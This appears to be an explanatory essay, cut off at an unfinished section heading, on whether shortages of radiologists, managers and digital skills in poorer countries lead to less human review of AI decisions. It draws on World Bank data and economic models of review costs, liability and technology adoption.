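# Scarce oversight and AI autonomy in poorer regions

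## Oversight, autonomy and the shortage of skilled people

Checking the work of artificial intelligence (AI) takes skilled people, and poor countries have far fewer of them than rich countries do. For example, a clinic may have an X-ray machine but no radiologist, the specialist doctor who reads medical images. Software can now screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, so the clinic could let the software decide alone which patients need further tests. It could instead send the images to a radiologist in a distant city and wait for an answer, or do no screening at all. It could also combine the first two options by letting the software clear the images that look normal and sending only the doubtful ones to the radiologist.

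Courts, tax offices, schools and banks will soon face versions of the same choice, because software spreads much faster than experts can be trained. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20, but middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch. Training a new radiologist takes roughly a decade. The question is whether places short of managers, specialists and regulators will therefore run AI with less human supervision than richer places do and, if so, who will bear the harm.

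### Review, capacity and autonomy

Human review means that a person checks an AI's output or action and can correct or stop it before it takes effect. If a radiologist in the capital looks through a sample of last month's images, this audit may well improve next month's results, but it is not human review, because the patients whom the software wrongly cleared went home weeks ago.

AI autonomy is how much people let an AI decide, whether or not anyone checks the results afterwards. Software that only sorts medical images, most suspicious first, has little autonomy, since a radiologist still reads every one. Software that sends patients home has a lot, and a monthly audit doesn't reduce it. Newer systems take autonomy further. An AI agent plans and carries out a sequence of steps towards a goal, using other software to do so, so a single instruction can hand over many decisions.

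*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people's capacity to oversee an AI from the oversight they achieve. It draws this distinction for AI companies that use AI to do their own research, not for clinics. The paper defines oversight of a process as the extent to which people understand it and exercise informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it includes expertise, labour and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is the oversight that takes place. An organisation with enough capacity may still skip the checking to save money or through negligence. The paper's main concern is the "oversight gap", which is how much oversight a process needs minus how much it gets.

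In a clinic, too, oversight capacity is the skilled people, time, tools and authority available to understand and correct what the AI does. Authority matters because a nurse who spots an error cannot correct it without permission to overrule the software. Buyers need oversight capacity too, because without skilled staff they have to rely on the vendor's claims. Before an AI system goes live, the World Bank wants every government agency to have staff who can turn users' needs into technical requirements, judge the system's outputs and understand how its parts connect.

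Capacity limits how much oversight a hospital can achieve, but the hospital may provide much less. One with ten radiologists may let the software run alone because their hours are expensive, while another may assign its only radiologist to check the software full time. A figure on the shortage of experts is therefore evidence only of how much oversight is possible. The need for oversight also varies. According to Chan and colleagues, it rises with the number of errors, the amount of output to check and the stakes, among other things. Errors may be more common in poor countries, since AI tends to work badly for people left out of its training data. A poor country may therefore need more checking per image than a rich one and have fewer people to do it.

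Much of the disagreement about what follows depends on two further ideas, leapfrogging and complementary skills. Leapfrogging is adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces, as many African countries did when they took up mobile phones without laying a landline network. Complementary skills are human abilities that make a technology more productive, and without them it yields little. As an example, *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) cites a study which found that retail banks gained little from information technology when they didn't reorganise the work around it.

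A country short of radiologists might be able to skip training them and go straight to software, much as some countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. But software may be worth much less without radiologists, in which case the countries that most need the help will get the least out of it. The World Bank holds that AI works best alongside reliable infrastructure, good education and strong institutions, all of which developing countries often lack. It also thinks that where skilled providers are in critically short supply, AI may be the only realistic way to offer some public services at scale. Perhaps it is right to hold both views, because the answer probably differs from task to task.

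### Less supervision per use, or more unsupervised AI in total

People who worry about unsupervised AI in poorer regions often run two claims together. One is that poorer regions supervise each use of AI less. The other is that they run more unsupervised AI in total. Let *N* be the number of decisions that a region hands to AI in a year, and *r* the share of them that a person reviews. The number that nobody reviews is then

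*U* = *N* × (1 − *r*).

The first claim is about *r* and the second is about *U*, and either can be true without the other.

The number of AI decisions that go unreviewed depends on both how many decisions a region hands to AI and what share of them people review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rich region hands AI 10 million decisions a year and people review 80% of them, leaving 2 million unreviewed. A poor region with the same population hands over 1 million and reviews only 20%, leaving 800,000 unreviewed, less than half the rich region's total. But if the poor region adopts AI eagerly because it has little else to offer its citizens, it might hand over 15 million decisions and, with a donor paying for the staff, review 85% of them. That would leave 2.25 million unreviewed, more than in the rich region, even though the poor region reviews a larger share.

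A patient who wants to know the chance that a person looked at her X-ray cares about *r*, while a regulator who fears that one faulty model will misread images in a thousand clinics at once has more reason to care about *U*. On present evidence, the claim about *U* looks harder to establish than the claim about *r*, because *N* still seems to be low in most poor countries. In the conclusion to its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, the World Bank judged that AI was spreading quickly in developing countries compared with earlier technologies, but that its users there were a small fraction of people and firms and used it less often and less deeply than users in advanced economies. Low use is a reason to expect few unsupervised decisions today, but not much reason to expect few later, because use could rise within a few years.

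### How scarce the skilled people are

Managers are often the people who would notice a new system in a factory or office going wrong. The best-known international comparison of how firms are managed is the World Management Survey, which grew out of work by the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen. Its interviewers telephone plant managers at manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 workers, ask open questions about 18 practices and score each answer from 1 (worst practice) to 5 (best). The managers do not know they are being scored, and the interviewers know nothing about the firm's performance. From 15,489 such interviews between 2004 and 2014, Bloom and colleagues calculated an average of 3.31 for the United States and 3.21 for Germany, against 2.61 for India, 2.55 for Kenya, 2.22 for Ethiopia and 2.03 for Mozambique. These data are old, but the World Management Survey's *Management Matters*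 (2023), which covers more than 40 countries, still ranks the United States first and Mozambique last.

Lemos and Scur (2014), in *Management Practices in Manufacturing in Mozambique*, described what low management scores look like on the factory floor. The 108 Mozambican firms in their sample averaged 2.01 on monitoring their own performance. A firm at that level has only rough measures of how its plant is doing, rarely discusses them and has no system for documenting its processes. Such a firm would probably also be slow to notice when software made mistakes, but this is a guess, since the survey does not cover the oversight of AI. The survey also scores practices rather than counting managers, and it omits much of what managers do. Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021), in *World Management Survey at 18*, list innovation, finance, pricing and marketing among the gaps, and concede that the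 scoring may miss informal practices.

The differences between countries are much larger for specialists and digital skills. The table combines the World Bank's count of radiologists, which draws on International Atomic Energy Agency data, with figures from *Competency*, the digital skills chapter of the bank's 2025 report. ICT stands for information and communication technology.

| | Low-income countries | Lower-middle-income | Upper-middle-income | High-income |
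|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists per million people | 1 | 14 | 72 | 104 |
| People with basic digital skills | under 5% | 21% | 38% | 66% |
| Share of the world's ICT specialists | under 1% | 17% | 29% | 53% |

The World Bank treats 100 radiologists per million people as the adequate minimum, and only high-income countries as a group reach it. All the low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. If a country had one radiologist per million people and one person in twenty had a single chest X-ray each year, each radiologist would face 50,000 images a year, or about 200 every working day, with no time left for other work. A national headcount can understate capacity, though, because clinics can send images abroad to be read if they can pay and their connection holds.

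The World Bank separates basic digital skills, such as using a smartphone, sending email and asking a chatbot simple questions, from two more demanding kinds of skill. One is knowing what AI can and cannot do. The other is competence in a particular job, which includes testing the AI's answers against knowledge of the subject and recognising when to overrule it or pass the case to someone better qualified. Human review needs this job competence, so even the 66% figure for basic digital skills in rich countries does not measure how many people could check an AI. The World Bank doubts that either of the more demanding skills will develop where basic digital skills are missing.

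The digital shortages also compound one another. The ITU (2025), the United Nations agency for digital technology, found that low-income countries often have both fewer people online and weaker skills among those who are. Some countries are also losing the people they train. By the World Bank's count, three to four times as much digital talent leaves Bangladesh, Lebanon, Nigeria and Ukraine as arrives. All of these skill figures deserve some caution because the data are thin. According to the ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025), only 88 countries have reported any skills data since 2020, and only 48 of those reported skill levels that allow comparison.

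Governments in poorer countries have also done less to tell their staff how to use AI. In early 2026 the World Bank surveyed 57 governments about generative AI. Only 17% of low-income and lower-middle-income governments had issued formal guidelines, compared with 54% of governments in the two richer groups. Another 48% of the poorer governments were still drafting theirs. No low-income government had bought official licences for its civil servants, and 33% of lower-middle-income governments had organisation-wide licences. The samples are small, with 12 countries in each of the two poorer groups, so 33% is about four governments.

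A lack of official rules does not seem to stop people from using AI tools. The World Bank cites a survey by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, of 560 people who work in courts across 96 countries. It found that 44% had used AI in their work and only 9% had received any guidance on it. Not all of them work in poor countries, so the survey shows that people often use AI without guidance, but not that this is more common in poorer places. Guidelines are also weak protection. Staff get used to warning screens and click through them, and the World Bank cautions against treating the existence of a rule as a safeguard, so the 54% in richer countries is less reassuring than it looks.

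Country averages also hide how unevenly skill is spread within each country. Bloom and colleagues found that a firm's country explains only 13% of the variation in management scores, and its industry another 10%. The remaining 77% lies among firms in the same country and industry. In Mozambique, Lemos and Scur placed 89% of firms within the range of the worst-managed quarter of American firms, but a handful scored close to 4. Plants owned by foreign multinationals score well almost everywhere, so one outside Maputo may be better placed to oversee AI than many family firms in Ohio. For radiologists, however, the hundredfold difference between the richest and poorest groups of countries is too large for local variation to cancel, even though remote districts in rich countries can lack specialists too.

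This unevenness makes it hard to infer from a national shortage of experts how well any particular system is supervised. The World Bank expects that in many countries with low AI use per person, adoption will stay within a few cities and elite institutions. Those are also the most likely places to find people who can check it, so AI in a country with very few experts might still get a reasonable amount of review. If AI goes instead to rural clinics and district offices that have no expert, because the need is greatest there, it will get almost none.

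Some people expect a shortage of skilled people to lead to unsupervised AI, because expert checking costs most where experts are fewest and organisations will economise on it. Others expect the shortage to keep AI out or keep it simple, because the missing people are the same ones who would have to install it, adapt it and make it profitable. Still others accept that AI will often run unsupervised in such places but argue that it can be better than nothing, since many patients would otherwise have nobody to read their X-rays.

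## The case that scarcity leads to unsupervised AI

The argument usually starts with leapfrogging. Mobile phones could spread across Africa without landlines because masts are cheaper and quicker to put up than copper lines. Mobile money similarly lets people keep and send money by phone even if they live far from a bank branch. According to the World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025), 84% of adults in low- and middle-income countries own a mobile phone, and 40% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024.

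Several writers expect AI to do something similar for expertise. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, advise poorer countries to use existing advanced models, which costs a fraction of building their own. They want AI-assisted diagnosis to stretch scarce clinical staff, and digital platforms to make up for missing teachers. Lloyd Coutts argues in *Mind the gap* that a small municipality with no analysts gains more from AI than a multinational that might use it to improve an already sophisticated operation by 15%, because the municipality can start monitoring its finances properly for the first time.

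But expertise differs from telephone lines. Nobody needs a landline to check that a mobile phone works, whereas radiologists are the people best able to check the software that replaces them. A country that skips radiologists therefore has hardly anyone who can tell when the software has misread an X-ray. Sirimanne and Tesfachew don't draw this conclusion, and neither does Coutts, who describes a municipal official using AI to flag transactions that deserve a closer look.

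Myanmar's rapid adoption of the internet may be a better precedent than mobile money for what happens when a technology arrives before the people who could police it. According to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), less than 1% of Myanmar's population was online in 2011 and roughly 44% by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used the new platforms to spread hate speech and disinformation, which worsened ethnic violence. One country can't show how often this happens, and Abungu and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of scarce oversight from those of the country's other problems.

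Mobile money has achieved less than its reputation suggests. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) credits M-Pesa, the Kenyan service, with reducing poverty and helping households through bad times, but finds much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy. Most technologies have not leapfrogged earlier ones, so the phone shows only that skipping a stage is possible.

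### Experts who see only the exceptions

In 2000, Luis Garicano introduced an economic model of how organisations cope when expert time is short. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the work that grew out of it. In the model, production creates problems of varying difficulty, and knowledge is the ability to solve them. Individuals hold this knowledge, and their time is limited. Teaching everybody everything would be very expensive, so less knowledgeable workers handle the routine problems and pass only those they cannot solve to experts.

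This arrangement saves a lot of expert time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each worker meets 1,000 problems a year and gets stuck on 100 of them, and that an expert who works 2,000 hours a year needs an hour per problem. She can support 20 workers if she sees only the problems they get stuck on, but only two if she sees every problem. An organisation with few experts therefore has a strong reason to keep routine work away from them.

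*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this model. Firms can turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. The paper compares autonomous AI, which can do the work itself as well as advise people, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. The economy produces more with autonomous AI, because not every piece of work needs a person. A government that cares mainly about total output would therefore have a reason to permit autonomy.

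A government that cares mainly about its least educated citizens might decide differently. In the model, the least knowledgeable people do better with non-autonomous AI, which helps them with hard problems and does not compete with them for routine work. Autonomous AI can leave them worse off than having no AI if it knows about as much as today's workers. It then takes over some of those workers' tasks, and the best experts support AI-driven production instead of helping human workers. If autonomous AI knows as much as today's experts, the least knowledgeable people gain too, because they can take their hard problems to it cheaply. A nurse with no radiologist to ask is in much the same position when she acts on the software's reading of an X-ray.

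The model describes a single economy and does not compare rich and poor ones, so it cannot show that poor countries will choose autonomy. It also misses a problem with supervising AI. The workers Garicano describes know when they are stuck, so experts can safely ignore everything else, but AI can be wrong without giving any sign of it. If the software misreads an X-ray and marks it as normal, the radiologist will never receive it as an exception. Somebody has to check cases the software did not flag to catch such errors, so AI saves less expert time.

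### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their theory around this problem. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) They expect computing power to keep pushing down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time. In their model, the cost of verification is

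expert's wage × feedback time ÷ stock of human experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. A programmer may know within seconds that a line of code fails, but a bank may need years to find out that it lent to the wrong people.

Firms can safely automate a task if the AI costs less than the worker it replaces and if verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. Many tasks will meet the first condition but not the second. Catalini and colleagues call this part of the economy the runaway risk zone. They expect firms to automate these tasks anyway, because the savings are immediate while the failures come later and often hurt somebody else.

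Catalini and colleagues do not apply their formula to poorer countries, so doing so here is an inference. Lower wages make verification cheaper, but a smaller stock of experience makes it more expensive. If a country's experts earned a quarter as much as those in a rich country but it had only a tenth of the experience to draw on, verification would cost two and a half times as much. Feedback probably takes longer, too. Staff at a clinic with paper records may never learn that a patient they sent home had tuberculosis. But nobody has estimated the formula from data on real reviewers, and it can indicate at most whether verification costs more or less in poorer countries, not by how much.

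Their theory predicts that experts will keep checking AI where failure is expensive, such as in hospitals and banks under strict regulation, while everyone else makes do with spot checks and automated tests. The best experts may end up in a few large firms that can afford to insure the AI's work. If this happens between countries as well as within them, a district hospital in Malawi is unlikely to get these experts.

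The shortage of experts may also make itself worse. People become experts partly by doing routine work for years, and Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will take that work away, a problem they call the missing junior loop. This would shrink an existing profession in a rich country, but in a country with one radiologist per million people it could prevent the profession from forming, because a hospital whose software already reads chest X-rays has less reason to pay for a trainee. Simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience, but it would also need funding.

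### When review is worth its cost

A simple model shows when an organisation should pay for human review. Let *V* be the value of handling a case, compared with leaving it alone. The AI makes an error with probability *p*, and each error causes a loss *L*. A reviewer catches a share *q* of the errors and costs *w* per case. On average, a case is then worth

- *V* − *pL* if the AI decides alone,
- *V* − (1 − *q*)*pL* − *w* if a person reviews the AI's decision, and
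- 0 if nobody handles the case.

Review prevents losses of *qpL* per case and costs *w*. It therefore beats the AI alone whenever *w* is less than *qpL*.

Suppose a clinic uses AI on a case worth 10. The AI errs 5% of the time, each error causes a loss of 100, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Without review, the expected value is 10 − 5 = 5. Review prevents an expected loss of 4, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. If review costs 2, the expected value rises to 7. If it costs 6, the expected value falls to 3, and the clinic does better to let the AI run alone. The clinic can make this choice without being negligent or short-sighted, even though it bears the full loss from its errors.

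Even when review is expensive, running the AI without it can be the worst option. Suppose that an error costs 250 and review costs 9. The AI alone yields −2.5 and the reviewed AI yields −1.5, so the clinic should not use the AI. But if the clinic bears only 30% of the loss from errors and patients bear the rest, the AI alone is worth 6.25 to the clinic and the reviewed AI is worth 0.25, so the clinic runs the AI without review. Patients then lose 8.75 per case on average, more than the clinic gains.

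The table compares these cases with another in which review is cheap but the clinic again bears only 30% of the loss. It assumes that the clinic receives the whole value of each case and pays for any review.

| Loss per error | Cost of review | Share of loss the clinic bears | AI alone, to the clinic | Reviewed AI, to the clinic | Clinic's choice | Best choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
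| 100 | 2 | 100% | 5 | 7 | Review | Review |
| 100 | 6 | 100% | 5 | 3 | AI alone | AI alone |
| 100 | 2 | 30% | 8.5 | 7.7 | AI alone | Review |
| 250 | 9 | 100% | −2.5 | −1.5 | No AI | No AI |
| 250 | 9 | 30% | 6.25 | 0.25 | AI alone | No AI |

Scarcity and weak liability are therefore separate causes of unsupervised AI, where liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. A clinic with full liability runs the AI alone if reviewers are too expensive. Training more radiologists would help there, but making the clinic pay more for its errors would achieve nothing, since it already pays for all of them. A clinic with weak liability also runs the AI alone, even where reviewers are cheap, because it can afford a radiologist but has no reason to use one.

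The model also limits the claim that poor regions will review less than rich ones. Suppose review costs 2 in a rich region and 6 in a poor one, with losses of 100 and full liability in both. Only the rich region has a reason to review when the AI's error rate is between 2.5% and 7.5%. Below 2.5%, neither does. Above 7.5%, both do, until the error rate passes 20% and the poor region stops using the AI. If AI keeps getting more accurate and the stakes stay the same, rich regions should drop review as well, and the gap would shrink.

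The AI's error rate may differ between the two regions. If gaps in its training data make it err on 8% of the poor region's cases, the AI alone yields 2 and the reviewed AI 2.4, so review is worth buying even at a cost of 6. But if the clinic believes a vendor who promises 5%, it will run the AI alone. A shortage of skilled staff can therefore lead to too little review in a second way, by leaving the clinic unaware of how much review the AI needs.

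Finally, a clinic can review only the cases where the chance of an error is above *w*/(*qL*), rather than all or none. With losses of 100, this threshold is 2.5% when review costs 2 and 7.5% when it costs 6. Scarcity then means fewer cases reach a person, much as in Garicano's hierarchies, but the hardest cases still do. This only works if the software is good at identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong.

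### Are experts really expensive where wages are low?

One objection is that review should be cheap in poor countries because people there earn less. In dollars, this seems to be true. *The Missing Middle Managers*, by Hjort, Malmberg and Schoellman, uses records from a pay consultancy to study what large firms in 146 countries pay managers and business professionals. An accounts assistant earned an average of $57,000 a year in the United States and $23,000 in Kenya. A firm can therefore hire someone in Nairobi to check invoices processed by AI for about 40% of the American salary.

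But the same people are very expensive relative to what the rest of the economy produces. The American assistant earns about half of US GDP per worker, while the Kenyan one earns about six times Kenya's. In the poorest tenth of countries, average pay in the sample was about $18,000, or 9.7 times GDP per worker, compared with 0.8 times in the richest tenth. In the poorest countries, the multiple also rose steeply with skill, from 5.8 for clerical staff such as secretaries to 13.1 for professionals such as accountants and 31.1 for senior managers. If checking an AI takes expertise, it requires the workers whose pay is highest relative to GDP per worker.

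The right comparison depends on how large the losses are. Suppose that review costs 2 in the United States, where a case is worth 10 and an error costs 100, and that review costs 40% as much in Kenya, or 0.8. If the case and the error were worth as much in dollars in Kenya, review would pay at any cost below 4 in both countries, so Kenya would have an even better reason to review than the United States. But if both are worth less in proportion to GDP per worker, review no longer pays in Kenya. When the Kenyan figures are rescaled so that a case is again worth 10, review costs 24 and is still worth only 4.

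Some losses are smaller where incomes are lower. A wrongly rejected invoice from a Kenyan shop is probably for a smaller sum than one from an American shop. A missed case of tuberculosis harms a Kenyan patient as much as an American one, but it may cost the Kenyan clinic much less, because courts often base compensation on lost earnings. A clinic that counts only its own costs will then treat the patient's illness as a small loss. Low payouts therefore encourage clinics to leave AI unsupervised, just as weak courts do, even where every victim sues and wins.

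The pay data deserve some caution as evidence about reviewers. They cover 2000 to 2015, and three-quarters of the observations come from multinationals. Hjort and colleagues compared them with national surveys for four countries and found that, in the poorest, pay in their sample matched that of only the top few per cent of earners. They cannot tell whether pay is high because skilled people are scarce or because large firms choose to pay more than they need to, perhaps to discourage dishonesty where contracts are hard to enforce. If firms are choosing to pay more than they need to, a district hospital could probably hire a competent checker for far less than a mining company pays its accountants.

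Review can be expensive even where wages are low. Its cost depends on the shadow price, meaning what one more hour of an expert's time is worth where experts are scarce. In an open labour market, the wage should end up close to the shadow price because employers compete for the same people. But a health ministry may pay radiologists on a fixed scale and be unable to find another for years. Suppose that checking one AI decision takes a radiologist a few minutes, costs 2 in wages and prevents a loss of 4. If she could use those minutes to read a scan that the software cannot, and doing so is worth 6, then checking the AI costs 6, which is more than the loss it prevents. The ministry should therefore give her the scan and leave the AI unsupervised.

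A private clinic that can hire her away at the official wage has no reason to take that scan into account. It will pay 2 to have its AI reviewed and get a benefit of 4, while the ministry's patient waits. A high shadow price therefore leads to unsupervised AI only when the organisation running the AI bears it, for example because it also decides how the same experts spend the rest of their time. This is true of many public health systems more than of banks. The shadow price can also be lower than the wage. Some countries train more graduates than their employers can afford to hire, and an unemployed doctor could check AI without taking her time from anyone. Reviewers working remotely from other countries could lower the shadow price further.

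### Liability where courts are weak

The table's 30% is invented, but the mechanism behind it is central to the theory of Catalini and colleagues. In their model, firms spend more on verification when they have to pay for a larger share of the damage. As that share approaches zero, spending falls to the lowest feasible level. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, would raise spending, and so would compulsory insurance. Catalini and colleagues also point out that verification produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use. Even firms with substantial liability may therefore do too little of it.

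Deployers in poorer countries plausibly bear less of the loss from AI errors, but the evidence is indirect. The economist Daniel Björkegren, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, asks what will happen when medical AI makes mistakes in places with few remedies for malpractice. He also cites a figure showing that 90% of people in Kenya settle disputes outside the formal justice system. Few of them would be likely to sue a software vendor, but a clinic may still face consequences because it has to deal with the patient's family and neighbours. The World Economic Forum (2026) similarly warned that where accountability is weak, harm concentrates among those least able to challenge it. It cited United Nations Development Programme assessments in 50 developing countries, which repeatedly found that governments and firms adopted AI before working out how to govern it. These assessments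 don't show how many AI decisions a person reviews.

Regulation could widen the difference between countries even if courts were equally good everywhere. Björkegren mentions a proposed law in New York that would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. Rich countries have many such professionals, along with laws and institutions built around their work, and he expects some of them to resist AI. Poorer countries have fewer of both, so they may allow uses that richer ones block. A New Yorker might have to see a doctor for advice that a patient in a poorer country could get directly from the AI.

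### Who makes the argument

Björkegren probably comes closest to holding the whole position. He cites figures that put skilled knowledge workers at under 10% of the workforce in many low- and middle-income countries, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Rich countries can give AI to people who already know the work, but where there are few such people, he thinks the more urgent question may be how to provide the service at all. Full automation could help less educated workers, who could, for example, ask an AI for a complete marketing strategy instead of help with a spreadsheet.

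The rest of the case draws on work about other questions. Catalini and colleagues explain why firms skip verification, but not why poor countries would skip more of it. Ide and Talamàs show that autonomous AI can raise output, but they make no assumptions about weak courts or missing regulators. Rethink Priorities expects AI-assisted diagnosis to bring specialist knowledge to places that cannot keep specialists, including through tools that support health workers, which keep a person involved. The claim that a shortage of experts leads to less review of each decision is an inference from these works, and no published study appears to have tested it by comparing similar AI systems in places with more and fewer experts.

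Björkegren does not recommend unsupervised AI. He expects even automated systems to need oversight from entrepreneurs and scientists with deep expertise, and he suspects that only the better-off developing countries, such as Brazil and India, have enough of them. If he is right, the countries with the fewest experts may be unable to get unsupervised AI to work, so they may not be the ones that run the most of it.

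## The case that scarcity keeps AI out or keeps it simple

Björkegren's doubt about the poorest countries suggests a rival prediction, that a shortage of skilled people will mostly lead to a shortage of AI. A clinic with no radiologist probably also has nobody who can choose screening software, connect it to the X-ray machine or notice when it stops working. It may never buy the software, or may buy something so simple that little can go wrong. Risky autonomy would then appear first in rich regions, which have the staff to set it up, and would reach poor regions late and in small amounts.

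Economists developed the theory behind this prediction long before today's AI, to explain why poor countries get so little out of technologies that anyone can buy.

### Why skilled people adopt first

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from American farming, where better-educated farmers had adopted productive innovations sooner than less-educated ones. They thought that education helped farmers judge information from farm journals and seed companies. Farmers who could tell a promising idea from a bad one expected more from innovating and risked less. A farmer with less schooling was "prudent to delay" until better-educated friends had profited from the new technique.

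Adopting AI late can partly substitute for oversight, because a hospital that buys a system three years after everyone else can find out which mistakes it made elsewhere. But those findings may not apply to the hospital's own patients. The World Bank cites a British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients, whose performance fell sharply on data from Vietnam because the patients there were so different. A Vietnamese hospital that waited for the good results from Britain would have overestimated how well the model would work on its own patients.

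Nelson and Phelps also put their idea into a model. Let *T* be the level of the best available technology and *A* the level that a country actually uses. The country improves faster when it is further behind and when its people are better educated:

growth rate of *A* = *φ* × (*T* − *A*)/*A*,

where *φ* rises with education. If *T* grows at a steady rate *λ*, the gap (*T* − *A*)/*A* settles at *λ*/*φ*. For example, let *φ* be 0.10 in a well-educated country and 0.02 in a poorly educated one. If the best technology improves by 2% a year, it ends up 20% ahead of what the first country uses and 100% ahead of what the second uses. If it improves by 6% a year, it ends up 60% and 300% ahead.

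In the long run, both countries improve as fast as the best technology does, so the poorly educated one keeps adopting new technology but stays behind. Faster progress widens its gap, and AI is progressing very fast. The model therefore suggests that poorer regions will use AI, but that it will be weaker or older than the AI rich regions use. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and any value of *φ* for AI would be a guess.

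### Tools designed for other people's staff

A second theory holds that imported technology suits the workers of the country that invented it. Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001) pointed out in *Productivity Differences* that rich countries did more than 90% of the world's research and development. Inventors there design for their paying customers, who employ many skilled workers. Poor countries buy the same machines, but their less skilled workers get less out of them.

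In their example, the American company Cummins arranged in the early 1960s for a Japanese firm and an Indian firm to build the same diesel truck engine. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and costs. The Indian plant's costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times as high, apparently because its workers lacked the technical skill to convert the drawings and specifications. Other firms avoided such trouble by not using the advanced technology. Most Kenyan maize millers kept the hammer mill, partly because the more productive roller mill took more skill to run and repair.

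Acemoglu and Zilibotti estimated how much this mismatch might affect output per worker. A standard model based on capital and schooling predicted that output per worker in poor countries would be about 41% of the American level. Their model, which includes the mismatch, predicted 28%, and the actual figure was 21%. If their model is right, the mismatch could account for about two-thirds of the gap between the standard prediction and the actual figure.

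Some medical AI has the same problem, because its designers assume that a specialist will use it. A program that highlights suspicious patches on an X-ray for a radiologist to judge is of little use to a nurse who can't judge them. The clinic may leave the program unused, as the Kenyan millers did the roller mill. But the nurse may also treat every highlighted patch as a diagnosis, so that a tool designed for supervised use runs unsupervised. The theory doesn't settle which will happen, though it may depend on how visibly the tool fails. The World Bank describes software for diabetic eye disease that rejected more than one in five of the nurses' pictures because its developers had trained it on pictures taken in different light. The nurses could at least see that it wasn't working, but they couldn't have if it had accepted the pictures and misread them.

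### How one weak step spoils the rest

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied this idea to whole economies. In his model, making a product takes several tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to

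*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives one task.

Treating tuberculosis works in much the same way. Staff have to take a usable X-ray, read it correctly, get the patient back for a confirming test, run the test properly and keep the patient on treatment. In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 people with tuberculosis, and each step except reading the X-ray succeeds 95% of the time. If software raises the success rate of reading from 60% to 90%, the clinic cures 733 people instead of 489, a gain of 244. In a clinic where the other steps succeed only 70% of the time, the same software raises the number of cures from 144 to 216, a gain of 72. If the software costs as much as 100 cures are worth, only the better-run clinic should buy it.

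In Kremer's model, firms also choose how complicated a technology to use. A product that takes more tasks can be worth more, but there are more ways to spoil it, so firms with less skilled workers do better with fewer tasks. A farmer, for example, can scatter seeds and wait, or can build terraces, dig irrigation ditches and raise seedlings in a nursery. Using an AI agent is more like the second method, because the work has many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it gets the whole job right only 67% of the time. An organisation without good staff to catch some of the mistakes may prefer a tool that does a single task.

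Many AI tools for poorer countries are simple ones that the World Bank calls "small AI". Nuru, for example, diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf and works on a phone with no internet connection. Cough Against TB, developed in India, analyzes the sound of a cough to identify people who need a proper tuberculosis test. Single-task tools are easier to evaluate than general ones, and a wrong diagnosis from Nuru can damage only one farmer's crop. But they may still run unsupervised, because a farmer who photographs a leaf usually has no agronomist to check the diagnosis.

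Kremer assumed that several mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. If that is true of checking AI, a hospital can't make up for a missing radiologist by hiring ten untrained reviewers. In a version of his model where tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled workers do the last ones, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. Approving an AI's output before it takes effect is one of these last tasks, so an organisation with nobody skilled enough to do it would be wise to use AI only for early tasks, such as preparing a draft that somebody will rewrite.

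### Better managers get more out of computers

The best statistical evidence that management and technology complement each other comes from Europe. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) studied shops, factories and offices in Britain between 1995 and 2003. In industries that rely heavily on information technology (IT), doubling a site's IT equipment was associated with 4.9% higher productivity if an American multinational owned the site, but only 1.2% if another multinational or a British firm did. Because all the sites were in Britain, American laws and customers cannot explain the difference. Sites also began to gain more productivity from their IT after an American multinational took them over, but not after another multinational did.

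A second dataset covered 720 firms in seven European countries and included management scores. American-owned firms scored higher on how they hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. When Bloom and colleagues controlled for these scores, American-owned firms' extra return from IT fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

If differences in management matter this much within Europe, they may matter more between the United States and Mozambique, although that is a long way to extrapolate. A second result fits the rival prediction less well. Monitoring and target-setting did not seem to affect how much firms gained from IT, yet these practices would help a manager notice an AI's mistakes. The skills whose shortage holds back adoption may therefore not be the ones oversight needs, and a firm could profit from AI while supervising it badly.

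### What firms have adopted so far

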